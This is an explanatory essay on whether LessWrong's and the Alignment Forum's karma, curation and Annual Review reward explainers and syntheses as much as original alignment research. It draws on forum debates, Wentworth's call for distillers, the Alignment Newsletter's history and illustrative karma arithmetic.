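# How karma, curation and annual reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reward explanatory posts

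## What explanatory posts are and what recognition the forums offer

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where people post work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers and users intend. Readers vote on the posts, moderators feature a few of them, and a year or more later the community votes again on which ones are still valuable. Much of the writing there explains someone else's idea more clearly or gathers a scattered debate into one place, without adding new research. People on both sites disagree about whether this work gets the recognition it deserves.

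### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason better. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and the early posts drew readers who cared about both subjects. According to the LessWrong FAQ, this is why a site about human rationality has so much writing about AI. Anyone may open an account and post, though moderators check what newcomers submit and reject some of it. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the site, counted 748 posts in November 2025.

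The Alignment Forum is smaller and mostly closed. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the same team opened a test version in July 2018 and launched the site that October to succeed the older Agent Foundations Forum. It started with 50 to 100 members, most of them researchers at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the team said it meant to add members slowly. An administrator later explained, in a discussion under the post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people whose work it has already noticed.

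LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, and an Alignment Forum member who likes a LessWrong post can promote it to the Alignment Forum. Outsiders therefore get onto the Alignment Forum by posting on LessWrong. Promotion gives a post a second audience and lets its author earn separate Alignment Forum karma and vote with it from then on.

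In the AI Alignment Forum's 2018 launch FAQ, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but they now thought a website could do peer review faster and more thoroughly. A later FAQ, still shown to newcomers as *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, adds the advantages of immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", meaning votes. If votes are meant to do some of the work of referees, voters' preferences matter a good deal. Researchers at laboratories and universities still publish papers, but a post can go up the same day, at any length, on a question that no journal covers. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main public place online for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas.

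The founders also wanted the forum to teach. In an appeal for donations, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that someone who tried to learn the field from public materials in 2017 either failed or needed more than 200 hours, and that by 2020 the best posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more measured in 2020, judging that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

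The researchers the AI Alignment Forum was built for wanted explanatory posts too, though somewhat less than new research. Before the launch, the forum's team asked invitees how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two. Thirty-four replied. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Attempts to package, explain or summarise earlier alignment research averaged 3.7, well ahead of AI forecasting at 2.2. The sample is tiny, and people may not vote for what they say they want to read, but this is a rare case of someone asking researchers directly.

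### Explainers, syntheses and original posts

An explanatory post is one whose main aim is to make existing ideas easier to understand. The label covers explainers and syntheses.

An explainer, which the forums call a distillation, re-explains one existing idea, paper or research agenda, usually someone else's. For example, Callum McDougall's "Induction heads - illustrated", from January 2023, uses diagrams to explain a small mechanism that other researchers had found inside language models. The mechanism lets a model recognize a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it the same way.

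A synthesis brings together many works or positions, as a literature review or field overview does. In "AI Safety Strategies Landscape" (May 2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie surveys the main proposals for making AI safe. The site estimates the post's reading time at 42 minutes.

An original post presents a new idea, argument or result. One of the best known is Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019). Christiano argued that AI could go badly wrong without a sudden coup by a single machine, as society increasingly pursues whatever is easy to measure and systems that seek influence spread through it.

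Many posts combine explanation with original work, and some have titles that show this. Two examples with LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* tag are "Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal" and "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques". Each restates a research programme that other people developed, then adds new criticism of it. A reader may vote for such a post because of either the explanation or the criticism.

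"Embedded Agents" is harder to classify. In it, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI use hand-drawn pictures to set out the puzzles facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The AI Alignment Forum lists the post among its top-voted and puts the series it belongs to first among its recommended introductions. One reader who followed that recommendation in late 2021 commented that the series was a confusing introduction. Judging by its main aim, it is probably an original post, but someone could reasonably classify it differently, and any count of posts by type will involve some judgment calls like this.

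The tag isn't a ready-made list of explanatory posts either, because it also includes contest announcements, a job advertisement and an argument that poker is a bad game for teaching people to reason. The site's advice to "aim to explain, not persuade" is about tone rather than a type of post, and it applies just as much to someone presenting a new theory.

### Research debt

The usual argument for rewarding explanation comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay about research in general whose leading example is mathematics. It borrows the programmer's notion of technical debt, the extra work a team faces later because it wrote code in a hurry. Researchers create a similar debt when they publish an idea in its first rough form and move on, because every reader must then do interpretive work that the author could have done once. As a field grows, so does this work, until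 people stop trying to follow one another and retreat into specialties. Olah and Carter called the remedy research distillation and thought that almost nobody was doing it. They believed that plenty of people would like to distill but find no career path or reliable employment in it, and that their colleagues do not regard it as a real research contribution. They considered this a bigger obstacle than researchers wanting their work to look difficult. They also noted that the digested version of an idea often cannot be published in the traditional way, which is one reason a forum, with no editor asking for novelty, looks like a natural place for it. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) still uses the term "research debt" to describe the problem.

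### Karma, curation and the Annual Review

A post's karma is the sum of the weighted votes on it, and a user's karma is the sum over everything that user has written. Posts with high karma stay near the top of the front page for longer, so they are more visible. High karma also gives an author standing, because readers can see the total by hovering over the author's name. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and authors above certain thresholds may moderate the discussion under their own posts.

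Moderators curate, or feature, a few posts a week. They look for posts that are "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important", criteria that a good explainer can easily meet. A curated post gets a star, a place on the homepage and an email to a mailing list. According to LessWrong, the list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and over half of them typically open the email.

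The Annual Review takes place each winter, when users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. LessWrong's page on the Review compares it to peer review. It mainly offers lasting recognition, through a place in the Best of LessWrong collection. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that 196 posts from 2024 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 of those went into the collection. Of the three forms of recognition, only the Review has come with money, at least in some years. The organisers gave prizes for the first four Reviews and turned the first three into printed books.

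An explanatory post can do well through the Review. When Lightcone Infrastructure described the Review to potential donors, it followed the description with a list of favourite posts that included Alex Zhu's FAQ on Paul Christiano's research agenda. The list reflects the taste of one organisation, which also runs the site.

### Reward per post, per hour and per reader

People who disagree about whether explanatory posts are well rewarded are often comparing different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an original post takes sixty hours to write and receives 120 karma, while an explainer takes ten hours and receives 60. The original post gets twice as much karma in total, but the explainer gets three times as much per hour of work. If the explainer also saves a thousand researchers an afternoon each, while nobody ever builds on the original post, then 60 karma seems too little for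 the explainer and 120 seems generous for the original post.

Reward per post is the easiest to measure because the scores are public. A table of average karma by type of post shows only reward per post.

Reward per hour is much harder to measure, since nobody records the hours. *Research Debt* argues that refining an idea often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A post's length doesn't show how long it took to make either. The site gives McDougall's piece on induction heads a reading time of three minutes, which is based on its word count and doesn't reflect the time spent on the diagrams. Karma doesn't follow time spent in any simple way. In November 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure hosted Inkhaven, a residency at which 41 writers had to publish something every day. Their 212 posts on LessWrong averaged 50 karma, against 27.8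 for everyone else's that month. The residents were a select group, so this doesn't prove that writing quickly helps, but it does show that a post written in a day can get more karma than posts that may have taken far longer.

The idea of research debt makes it important to compare a post's reward with its value to readers, but this is the comparison with the least data. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about thirty hours in total. Karma does not measure such savings. A student who finds an explainer through a search engine two years later, learns what they needed and leaves without opening an account adds nothing to its score. Karma also misses some of the value of original posts, which may lie in research that other people do afterwards, so it is not obvious which type loses more.

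No controlled study appears to have settled how well the forums reward explanation, and there are three competing views. One is that they reward it well, since clear explainers and syntheses can earn high karma, attract the moderators' attention and be included in the Review. Another is that they under-reward it, because good explanation takes as much skill and work as research and saves readers far more time than its karma reflects. The third is that the category matters less than the writer's skill and the insight the post adds. On this view, an excellent explainer will do better than a mediocre original post, and a routine summary will do badly whatever the forum's attitude to summaries.

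## The case that the forums reward explanation well

People who think the forums reward explanation well can point to LessWrong's own rules. Moderators sort new posts into frontpage posts, which every visitor sees by default, and personal blogposts, which mostly reach readers who change a setting or go looking for them. The rules require a frontpage post to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not to depend on recent events, and to try to explain rather than persuade. Moderators curate only frontpage posts, so a writer who wants a post curated has to meet those criteria first.

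Original posts can meet these criteria too, but an explainer of someone else's idea meets the last two almost automatically, because it seldom depends on recent news and usually doesn't argue for a cause.

The voting advice is equally favorable to explanation. An upvote means "I want to see more of this", and a downvote means the opposite. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* repeats the advice and adds that people may want more of something even if they disagree with it. Neither page includes an instruction to judge originality, which a journal would give its referees. Someone who finally understands an old idea because of a post has a good reason to upvote it.

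### Novelty is welcome but optional

LessWrong has no general rule that a post must say anything new. *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*, written for the open beta of the rebuilt site, comes closest by listing "usefulness, novelty, and fun" as aims. It also discourages topics that the wider public already discusses a lot, since it is harder to say something new about them. That might count against a general introduction to AI risk, but hardly against an explainer of an obscure alignment agenda. The guidelines list what is prohibited, such as harassment and spam, separately from these aims.

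Newcomers face a stricter test. *[New] Rejected Content Section* reproduces some of the messages moderators send when they reject a new user's first submission. In one, on "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" (101-level means introductory), moderators say they look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence "and/or" a contribution that builds on earlier discussion, so novelty is only one way to qualify. Still, moderators may well reject a newcomer's basic introduction to alignment before anyone can vote on it, so explanatory posts are more welcome from people who already have an account in good standing.

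LessWrong's history also supports the optimistic view. The site grew up around the Sequences, a long series of blog posts by Yudkowsky that it still urges new users to read. In a 2014 comment, reported in a footnote to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky estimated that they were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a determined reader could find elsewhere and 15% original ideas. He added that choosing and combining the ideas was also a form of originality. If his estimate is roughly right, the most honoured text on the site is largely a synthesis. However, he was guessing about his own work, and a site's founder can expect an audience that other explainers can't.

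The Alignment Forum sets a higher bar for quality but doesn't exclude explanation. Its team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that anything a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab is welcome, and that they hoped the forum would become the field's archive and library. Researchers often explain other people's work to colleagues, and a library should include explanations as well as first reports of new results.

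### Why a larger audience brings more karma

These rules allow explanatory posts but don't guarantee them votes. There is reason to expect votes because karma is a sum, so two hundred mildly pleased readers usually add more to a post's score than ten delighted ones. People also tend to vote only when they feel able to judge what they have read, and most readers of a technical post don't. More readers feel able to judge an explainer of the same result, which probably also attracts more readers to begin with.

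A rough formula for a post's karma is:

karma = readers × share able to judge × share of those who vote × average weight of a vote

The average weight accounts for downvotes, which lower it. An ordinary upvote adds one or two points, and a strong upvote can add more. The figures below are invented.

| | Readers | Able to judge | Of those, vote | Average weight | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical original post | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 3 | 60 |
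| Explainer of the same result | 1,500 | 60% | 10% | 2 | 180 |

The original post gets 20 votes and the explainer gets 90. The explainer's score is three times as high, even though in this example the readers who understand the original are twice as likely to vote and their votes count for 50% more, as they might if those readers were experienced users with a lot of karma. With the other figures unchanged, the explainer would stay ahead as long as more than 20% of its readers felt able to judge it.

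In practice, high karma brings a post more readers, so an early lead tends to grow. But in a LessWrong discussion of how people vote, some users said they look at the current score and push it toward the total they think a post deserves. A member of the site's team described withholding an upvote when others had already given a post enough encouragement. If many users do this, popular explainers will gain less from their large audiences than the formula suggests.

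A commenter on *Niche vs broad appeal posts*, an informal EA Forum essay about karma and usefulness, thought that people mostly vote for what they expect others to find useful and rarely for what they find useful themselves. The commenter considered this a serious defect because the score then loses information about what helped the voters. But this kind of voting would benefit explanatory posts, since an expert who learned nothing from one might still upvote it for newcomers.

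The argument is weaker for Alignment Forum karma. The voters there are a small group of researchers, most of whom can follow technical work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of them read both posts. Half feel able to judge the original and 30% of those vote, while three-quarters feel able to judge the explainer and 20% of those vote. Each post gets 12 votes, so if all votes have equal weight, the explainer no longer scores higher. A writer might do well in ordinary karma with an explainer that earns little from the researchers whose opinion matters most to a career in the field.

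Some forum users have made the same prediction without the arithmetic. One user listed reasons why upvotes on the EA Forum and LessWrong are a poor guide to a project's impact, the first being that accessible and introductory material gets more of them. Another replied that making a post more accessible also increases its impact, because more people can use it, although it probably increases the upvotes by more. If that is right, an explainer earns at least part of its extra karma by helping more people, as a supporter of the present system would want.

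In the comments on *Writing advice*, a post by one of the coaches at the Inkhaven residency, a long-standing LessWrong author listed three successful posts that had taken a lot of effort: a book summary, an explanation of a model used in psychotherapy, and an attempt to demystify meditation. The author wrote all three specifically for LessWrong, considering how to present each idea so that its readers would find it especially interesting. Other careful posts by the same person did poorly, including some written for a broader audience. These are one person's recollections, and none of the three posts is about AI, but they show that the site can reward someone well for explaining ideas that came from elsewhere.

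### The EA Forum's complaint about karma

The fullest account of the audience-size effect comes from two members of the team that maintains the EA Forum, which runs on the same software as LessWrong. They see the effect as a problem and argued that the forum's karma system gives too much credit to posts on which everyone can have an opinion. The forum's readers have separate interests, such as global health, animal welfare and forecasting, but nearly all of them care about the effective altruism community. A post about the community therefore attracts voters from every group, as does a post that requires no technical background. Since most votes are upvotes, more voters usually means more karma.

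Their main evidence was that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the community, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Anyone who judged the forum by its top posts would get a distorted picture. They also worried about the effect on writers, and imagined someone who posts about a problem with randomised trials and gets a little appreciation, then dashes off a post about the site's font and gets far more. After enough experiences like that, the writer may start to believe the font matters more.

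*Niche vs broad appeal posts* describes the effect by treating a post's total usefulness as the number of readers multiplied by how much it helps the average reader. By this measure, a specialised post that helps a few people enormously can be as useful as a general one that helps many people slightly. Karma will still favour the general post, because even a reader whose whole project was rescued by the specialised post can give it only one strong vote. The author, who also worked on the EA Forum, thought this was basically fine as long as everyone who needed the specialised post saw it. Those readers often miss it because it drops off the front page too quickly.

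The two team members were considering a separate tab for community opinion, hidden from the front page by default, and a clearer name for the "Top" sorting option. They were more than 90% sure they would do something, but much less sure what. They already set a somewhat higher bar for community posts in the forum's digest. One commenter suggested reducing the value of votes on community posts. Another wanted the team to pick out good specialised posts that few people were seeing. *The Featured page* has since described something similar, with manually selected posts shown first.

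A different commenter suggested ranking posts by karma per reader, which would only partly correct the audience-size effect. In the invented example above, the explainer would still rank higher, with 0.12 karma per reader against 0.06 for the original post. Dividing by the number of readers *able to judge* each post would reverse the order, giving the original 0.6 and the explainer 0.2, but no website can count those readers.

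Several people thought there was little to fix. One asked what entitled the team to decide which posts were more important. Another pointed out that a high score is useful because it shows ordinary readers that a post is both interesting and accessible, and that most readers aren't qualified to assess specialised work. On this view, high karma is a fairly reliable sign of quality, but low karma is weak evidence of poor quality, because a good post may be too technical for most people. One of the two team members replied that they cared less about matching karma to importance than about getting useful posts to the right readers.

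The dispute offers limited encouragement to people who write explainers. Both sides accepted that accessible posts get more votes and disagreed about whether that was bad. But the 2022 figures compare community posts with everything else and don't separate explainers from original research, so an explainer of a technical paper might easily have been among the posts that did worse.

### Popular for the wrong reasons

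If broad appeal brings karma, careful exposition is only one way to earn it, and perhaps not the easiest. A post about a quarrel within the community might take an hour to write and teach nobody anything. If, to use invented figures, it had 2,000 readers, 90% of them felt able to judge it, and 15% of those voted with an average weight of 2, it would earn 540 karma, three times as much as the explainer and nine times as much as the original.

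LessWrong's rules provide a partial defence by keeping most of this material off the homepage. In *1/9/2018 Update* (2018), an administrator said that politics, discussion of the community and persuasive calls to action belong on personal blogs. *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction* explains that people naturally read a lot of "social stuff", which would take over without some pressure in the other direction. The comment also suggests that someone with a theory about how communities work could publish it on the frontpage and apply it to LessWrong in a personal post. That arrangement favours exposition quite directly. The open-beta guidelines went further and said that karma from community posts wouldn't count toward sitewide totals, but the current FAQ doesn't mention this exception.

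The defence works less well against opinion on the site's main subjects. A provocative take on AI can pass for an attempt to explain, and it may do better than a patient account of the evidence. *Writing advice* tries to explain why the Inkhaven residents' hurried posts often outdid those they had worked hardest on. The hurried posts tended to be short and casual, assume little background and make a controversial claim, while the laborious ones were long, formal and full of qualifications. The LessWrong moderator who featured *Writing advice* said it raised the question of what the site should reward.

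Some items on that list help a good explainer, which should also be brief, informal and readable without much background. The coach's own essay on how trees evolved did well on LessWrong and elsewhere, although few readers can have cared about the subject beforehand. The coach credited this partly to thinking about what a curious non-specialist would already know. Controversy is harder for an explainer, because an accurate summary of someone else's position rarely gives readers anything to argue about, and a summary of a dull source may be dull too. The same coach once summarised an 83-page report on biological threats, and very few people took an interest. One who did was a major funder of biosecurity work, who was grateful not to have to read the original. Such a reader matters a great deal to a writer but can add at most one strong vote to a post's karma.

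Fast voting adds to the problem. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021) argues that a reader who skims everything and votes at once has far more influence than one who thinks before each vote, because the skimmer casts more votes. This favors ideas that are easy to like over subtle ones. A short illustrated explainer might do well among skimmers, but a faithful explanation of a hard proof takes an hour of concentration, and many of its readers will leave before voting.

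The essay proposes separating thanks from quality. Readers could press one button to show gratitude and also rate the post out of five stars, with more weight given to ratings from people whose past ratings had agreed with moderators' considered judgments. The suggested criteria include clarity, correctness and informativeness, and an excellent explainer could score full marks on all three. They also include interestingness, which the essay defines partly by novelty. Under that system, an explainer could no longer rely on the size of its audience for a high rating, and it might lose part of a star for containing nothing new.

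## The case that the forums under-reward explanation

An explanatory post can draw a large audience and still not be worth the time it took to write. People who think the forums under-reward explanation often start from *Call For Distillers* (2022), in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the field has too few people who can explain its work.

### A shortage of people who explain

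Wentworth thought that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas so that others can follow them, and that even those who do it better spend a lot of time on it. He gave the example of his own post showing that two mathematical definitions of abstraction are equivalent. He published it about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so much work. Even then he didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still hadn't written a good explanation of why the result was interesting.

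He proposed that some people specialise in explaining. An independent distiller would take other people's published work, work out the intuition behind the mathematics, invent new examples and explain what the result is for. An adjunct distiller would work alongside one researcher or small team and regularly write up their thinking, which would save the researchers time and might speed up the research.

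Wentworth named one existing example of each. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about alignment, which means much of his audience is outside the forums. Mark Xu had written up ideas from Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, but Wentworth believed Xu did this to become a researcher later. Neither is an example of someone building a career in explanation through forum recognition.

Wentworth didn't blame karma for the shortage, and it may have other causes. An EA Forum comment suggests that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, so most people who could distill well become researchers instead, for reasons such as status and impact. If status draws them away, the forums may be giving explanation too little of it, but if they leave because research does more good, voters may be right to prefer research.

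Others took up the call by organising a distillation contest for students and a distillation practicum. Hazell (2022), in *Another call for EA distillers*, asked for someone to summarise the effective altruism community's important ideas as a dedicated job. In May 2024 the contest announcement had 102 points on the EA Forum and Hazell's call had 68, while an explainer of Hubinger's ideas, written for a training programme, had 15 on LessWrong. But explainers did not always score lower than calls for them, since "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", an illustrated explainer of a difficult mathematical framework, had 174.

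A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought some of the distillations that followed it were great but many were "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People often write distillations while learning a subject, before they are any good at it. If other readers feel the same way as the reviewer, a skilled explainer may lose votes because of weaker posts with the same label.

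### Whether encouragement and money would help

The LessWrong user riceissa thought Wentworth's post and the student contest had misjudged the problem. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (riceissa, 2022) compared four strategies: encouraging people, paying them, mentoring them, and studying exposition as a science.

Encouraging people to write explanations should work if many can already explain well and only need a push. Payment should work if they need the money to make time for it, or if funders can identify the few who are good. riceissa doubted that many such people exist, because he or she thought that exposition depends heavily on taste, that basically nobody can do it well reliably, and that it is hard to learn alone. If so, relying on encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations. Mentorship makes sense if explaining is this hard to learn, but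 it reaches few people and keeps what the mentors know within a small circle.

riceissa therefore wanted the scientific approach to lead, with the other three in support. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs, but a university course reliably teaches them to write good ones. No comparable course exists for explanations, though riceissa expected that someone could eventually create one.

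The follow-up, riceissa's *Exposition as science* (2022), suggests what such research might involve, including a method for choosing mathematical examples. Textbooks mostly give obvious examples, but readers also need surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. For prime numbers, the obvious example could be 7, the surprising example 2 (the only even prime), the obvious non-example 10 and the surprising non-example 91 (which looks prime but is 7 × 13).

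Another project was a blog of solutions to the exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. It included alternative proofs, notes on how to think about each exercise and a paid independent review. riceissa covered about a third of the exercises before moving on to other things.

Some improvements in exposition require new mathematics. Sheldon Axler had to rework many proofs so that his linear algebra textbook could delay determinants, a standard but unintuitive tool. riceissa wondered whether exposition of this kind differs much from research.

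Wentworth broadly accepted the criticism. He replied that his call had been worth making because it took little effort to write, but that it hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. However, he thought great explainers should be unusually easy to identify, because their work is public and people with less expertise can judge it. This is a problem for the view that the forums under-reward explanation, since voters who can recognise a great explanation can also upvote it.

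Wentworth did caution that readers may think they have understood something when they haven't. The remedy is to try using the new knowledge, but few people are likely to do that before they vote. Another commenter warned that writers who don't understand the subject well enough will produce "very popular but misleading explanations".

### What a vote leaves out

Voters see the finished post but not the discarded drafts. A successful explanation also makes its subject look easy, so readers may assume it was easy to write. One of riceissa's commenters suspected that people also resist simple explanations because they expect great wisdom to demand sacrifice, so simplicity can feel disrespectful to the subject. The commenter also suggested that it can be painful to watch others learn in an hour part of what took years of work.

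Readers may also give the credit to whoever had the idea. Someone who learns a theorem from an explainer may mostly admire the person who proved it. This is plausible, but it probably affects reputation more than karma, because a reader can upvote both the explainer and the original post.

Timing may matter more, because people who read a post later may be less likely to vote on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explainer saves each reader an hour. A hundred people read it in the first week and ten a month read it for the next five years, so it saves 700 hours, 600 of them after the first week. If one in five early readers votes but only one in fifty later readers does, the post gets 20 early votes and 12 late ones. The later readers receive 86% of the benefit but cast 38% of the votes.

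Original posts have late readers too, so this puts explanatory posts at a disadvantage only if people keep reading them for longer than they read original posts. That seems likely for an introduction to a settled idea and unlikely for a summary of the week's news.

Paying for explanations has a similar problem. Wentworth declined to offer bounties for explanations of his own posts because he didn't want the overhead, and noted that they would be for everyone except him. The readers who would benefit are scattered, and each gains too little to commission an explainer alone. One reader of the call suggested paying set amounts for explainers that reached 10, 25 and 50 Alignment Forum karma, but those payments would also undervalue explanation if karma does.

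Beginners who write explanatory posts learn the subject as well as earning karma. One researcher described spending a few months on unoriginal teaching material as a great way to learn the field. An expert who already understands the material gets much less out of writing it up, so any shortfall in recognition is likely to be worst for the people best able to explain.

### Three days of work for 24 karma

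"Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions" explains a piece of Wentworth's mathematics, and its author recorded how long it took to write. The mathematics concerns an agent that makes several decisions, each with different information. Roughly, if no other set of choices would do better in one possible situation without doing worse in another, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility given what it knows at each decision.

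The explainer took about three days. The author spent only two or three hours understanding the mathematics and most of the rest explaining it. The author also sent Wentworth several drafts and discussed them with him, which probably took about two hours of Wentworth's time. In May 2026 the post had 24 karma.

At eight hours a day, that is one point of karma per hour. The Inkhaven residents' posts averaged 50 points, so even one that took a full eight-hour day would have earned about six points per hour. The comparison is rough, because the residents were writing more than three years later, often for a wider audience. A few strong votes would also change a score as low as 24 considerably.

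It isn't clear that voters misjudged this post. The author thought it used far too many words to make a fairly obvious point, and that Wentworth was a poor choice of subject because he already wrote better than most alignment researchers. Explaining Christiano's notoriously opaque posts, or interviewing researchers about ideas they were too busy to write down, would probably have been more valuable.

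The original post doesn't seem to have done any better. It was probably Wentworth's "[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning", which had 22 karma in May 2024. If so, the explainer and the original earned almost the same karma, and both scores were probably low because few people wanted to read about the theorem.

### The digests that stopped

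Rohin Shah began the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest that summarises new alignment research and gives opinions on it, in April 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley. A year later Shah estimated that each issue took about 15 hours, for a total of 700 to 800 hours so far. Only 300 to 400 of those hours were extra, because Shah would have read and summarised many of the papers anyway.

The Alignment Newsletter's readership grew steadily without publicity. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers, up from 889 two years earlier, with about 950 opening a typical issue. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, the list had passed 2,600 by May 2022.

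Karma hardly reflected this. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) collects the issues on LessWrong. In November 2025, the median score of all 173 issues was 19 and the highest was 70. At 15 hours an issue, the median issue earned little more than one point per hour of work, much like the three-day explainer. The scores don't measure how much email subscribers valued the newsletter, since reading an email doesn't register a vote.

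The newsletter's one-year retrospective got 94 karma, more than any issue. Issue 172, which contained an apology for a long gap and a list of jobs and prizes instead of research summaries, got 54, more than all but three of the other issues.

Shah did get recognition in other ways. After the first year, Shah was best known for the newsletter, and researchers' thanks had persuaded Shah that it was worth continuing. Shah wrote that reputation alone would not have justified the time.

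Pay attracted contributors to the Alignment Newsletter for a while. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), everyone who helped could be paid, and the newsletter had eight active summarisers. By 2021, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again writing most of the content. Shah still considered the recruitment a success but had chosen not to repeat it because the newsletter now explained fewer papers at greater length and reflected Shah's own views more closely.

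In July 2022 Shah blamed the long gap on being very busy and "a bit tired of writing it". Shah planned to resume, not necessarily every week, but the series ended after one more issue.

The second digest lasted about eight months. From August 2022, Zoe Williams summarised each week's top posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, with support from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The EA Forum's *Weekly Summaries (project)* page lists 29 issues, with a median of 26 points on that forum. The first got 144, and the notice that the series was stopping got 51. In *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries*, Williams (2023) attributed the break to a new job managing AI governance research at Rethink Priorities. The organisation planned to hire a replacement and expected to resume the series in four to six months.

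Three months later, McDoodles (2023) posted *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*, a substitute written by a language model. It got 59 points, although the model had muddled some authors' names. One reader was delighted because they had very much missed the weekly summaries. Another newsletter, Future Matters, cited recent progress in AI as one reason its authors were reluctant to keep putting time into it.

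Neither Shah nor Williams mentioned low karma as a reason for stopping. Tiredness and a better job are reasons we would expect if digests brought their authors too little, but people also tire of popular work and leave good jobs for better ones. Williams's readers clearly valued the digest, but Williams still stopped writing it.

### Effort and karma for other kinds of post

A laborious explainer's low karma doesn't suggest that voters undervalue explanation unless equally laborious posts of other kinds do better, and often they don't. In *Writing advice*, subtitled *Why people like your quick bullshit takes better than your high-effort posts*, the Inkhaven coach eukaryote says that some of the pieces that took the most effort, or that eukaryote was proudest of, had received no notable comments.

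Kaj Sotala, the long-standing LessWrong author who replied to the essay, also listed karma scores, and effort predicted them poorly. The book summary scored highest, with 336, followed by the posts on psychotherapy and meditation, with 295 and 241. Three other posts that took a lot of effort had 57, 44 and 2. The one with 57 was a technical argument about evolution that Sotala considered quite important. A low-effort post had 163.

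Another LessWrong user compared posts to food at a market, where customers care about taste and price, not whether the cook spent seven minutes or seven hours. A commenter on eukaryote's essay thought that hard-working writers often put their effort into the wrong thing, such as adding detail. On that view, three days spent making a proof clear could raise a post's score, but three days making the post more complete might lower it.

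This reply answers the charge that voters are unfair to explainers, but not Wentworth's worry that there are too few of them. If karma doesn't depend on how long any post took to write, writers who want karma still have a reason to choose posts that take less time, and a careful explanation of difficult mathematics is rarely quick to write.

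## The case that skill and added insight matter more than the type of post

Some people who replied to *Call For Distillers* doubted that explaining and research were separate jobs. If they were right, it is partly a mistake to ask which the forums reward more, because many posts do both and readers may just be responding to how good a post is.

### Where explaining and research overlap

One alignment researcher weakly disagreed that distillation is a different kind of activity from original research. Like distillers, researchers read things, get confused and slowly become less confused, but they often don't take the time to write down how they got there. Someone who studies a paper to teach it may notice a mistake, or discover that the whole argument is wrong, and that discovery is original research.

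This researcher had spent much of the previous five months on teaching material, doing less new research as a result, and suspected they had learned more from writing it than any reader would from reading it. The post's karma doesn't reflect that kind of benefit, though the karma of the author's later research might.

The Alignment Forum user carboniferous_umbraculum agreed and guessed that the distinction came from people thinking of alignment as mathematics, where the standard unit of work is a theorem. A theorem may be badly written up, but nobody can argue with it much, so someone else can explain it later. Conceptual alignment research is more like a long, messy argument, with objections, clarifications and retractions scattered across blogs, papers and talks. Clarifying a position is a normal part of such an argument, and it is hard to say which contributions are distillations.

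The same user's criticism of a paper by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how much original work can depend on explanation. The paper set out open problems about a kind of mathematical estimate, but mentioned possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in the final appendix. carboniferous_umbraculum couldn't see why anyone should drop other work for these problems. Someone from ARC replied that this was a reasonable opinion and that ARC needed to explain publicly why the work would be valuable (*All of carboniferous_umbraculum's Comments + Replies*).

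A mathematician who replied to Wentworth had seen poor explanation cause problems in enumerative geometry. Incomplete explanations are standard there, whereas authors in arithmetic geometry have to explain themselves carefully. The looser habit sometimes lets people work faster, but it leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later. Authors can also miss a critical point because they never wrote the details down. The mathematician admitted that this was mainly a complaint about rigour, and that not many colleagues would call the habit bad.

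*The benefits of distillation in research* suggests another way explaining helps research. Researchers often solve a problem by reframing it until it resembles one that somebody has already solved. Someone who has summarised a lot of other people's work has more framings to try and can recall them faster. This model of how research works is plausible, but the essay doesn't present it as a finding.

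Others thought research and distillation required different levels of ability. One commenter believed that a fairly large group of aspiring alignment researchers would never be good enough to do very effective research, and that many of them might achieve more as distillers. The two jobs could still overlap a good deal, since following a proof well enough to explain it uses some of the same skills as finding it but is usually easier.

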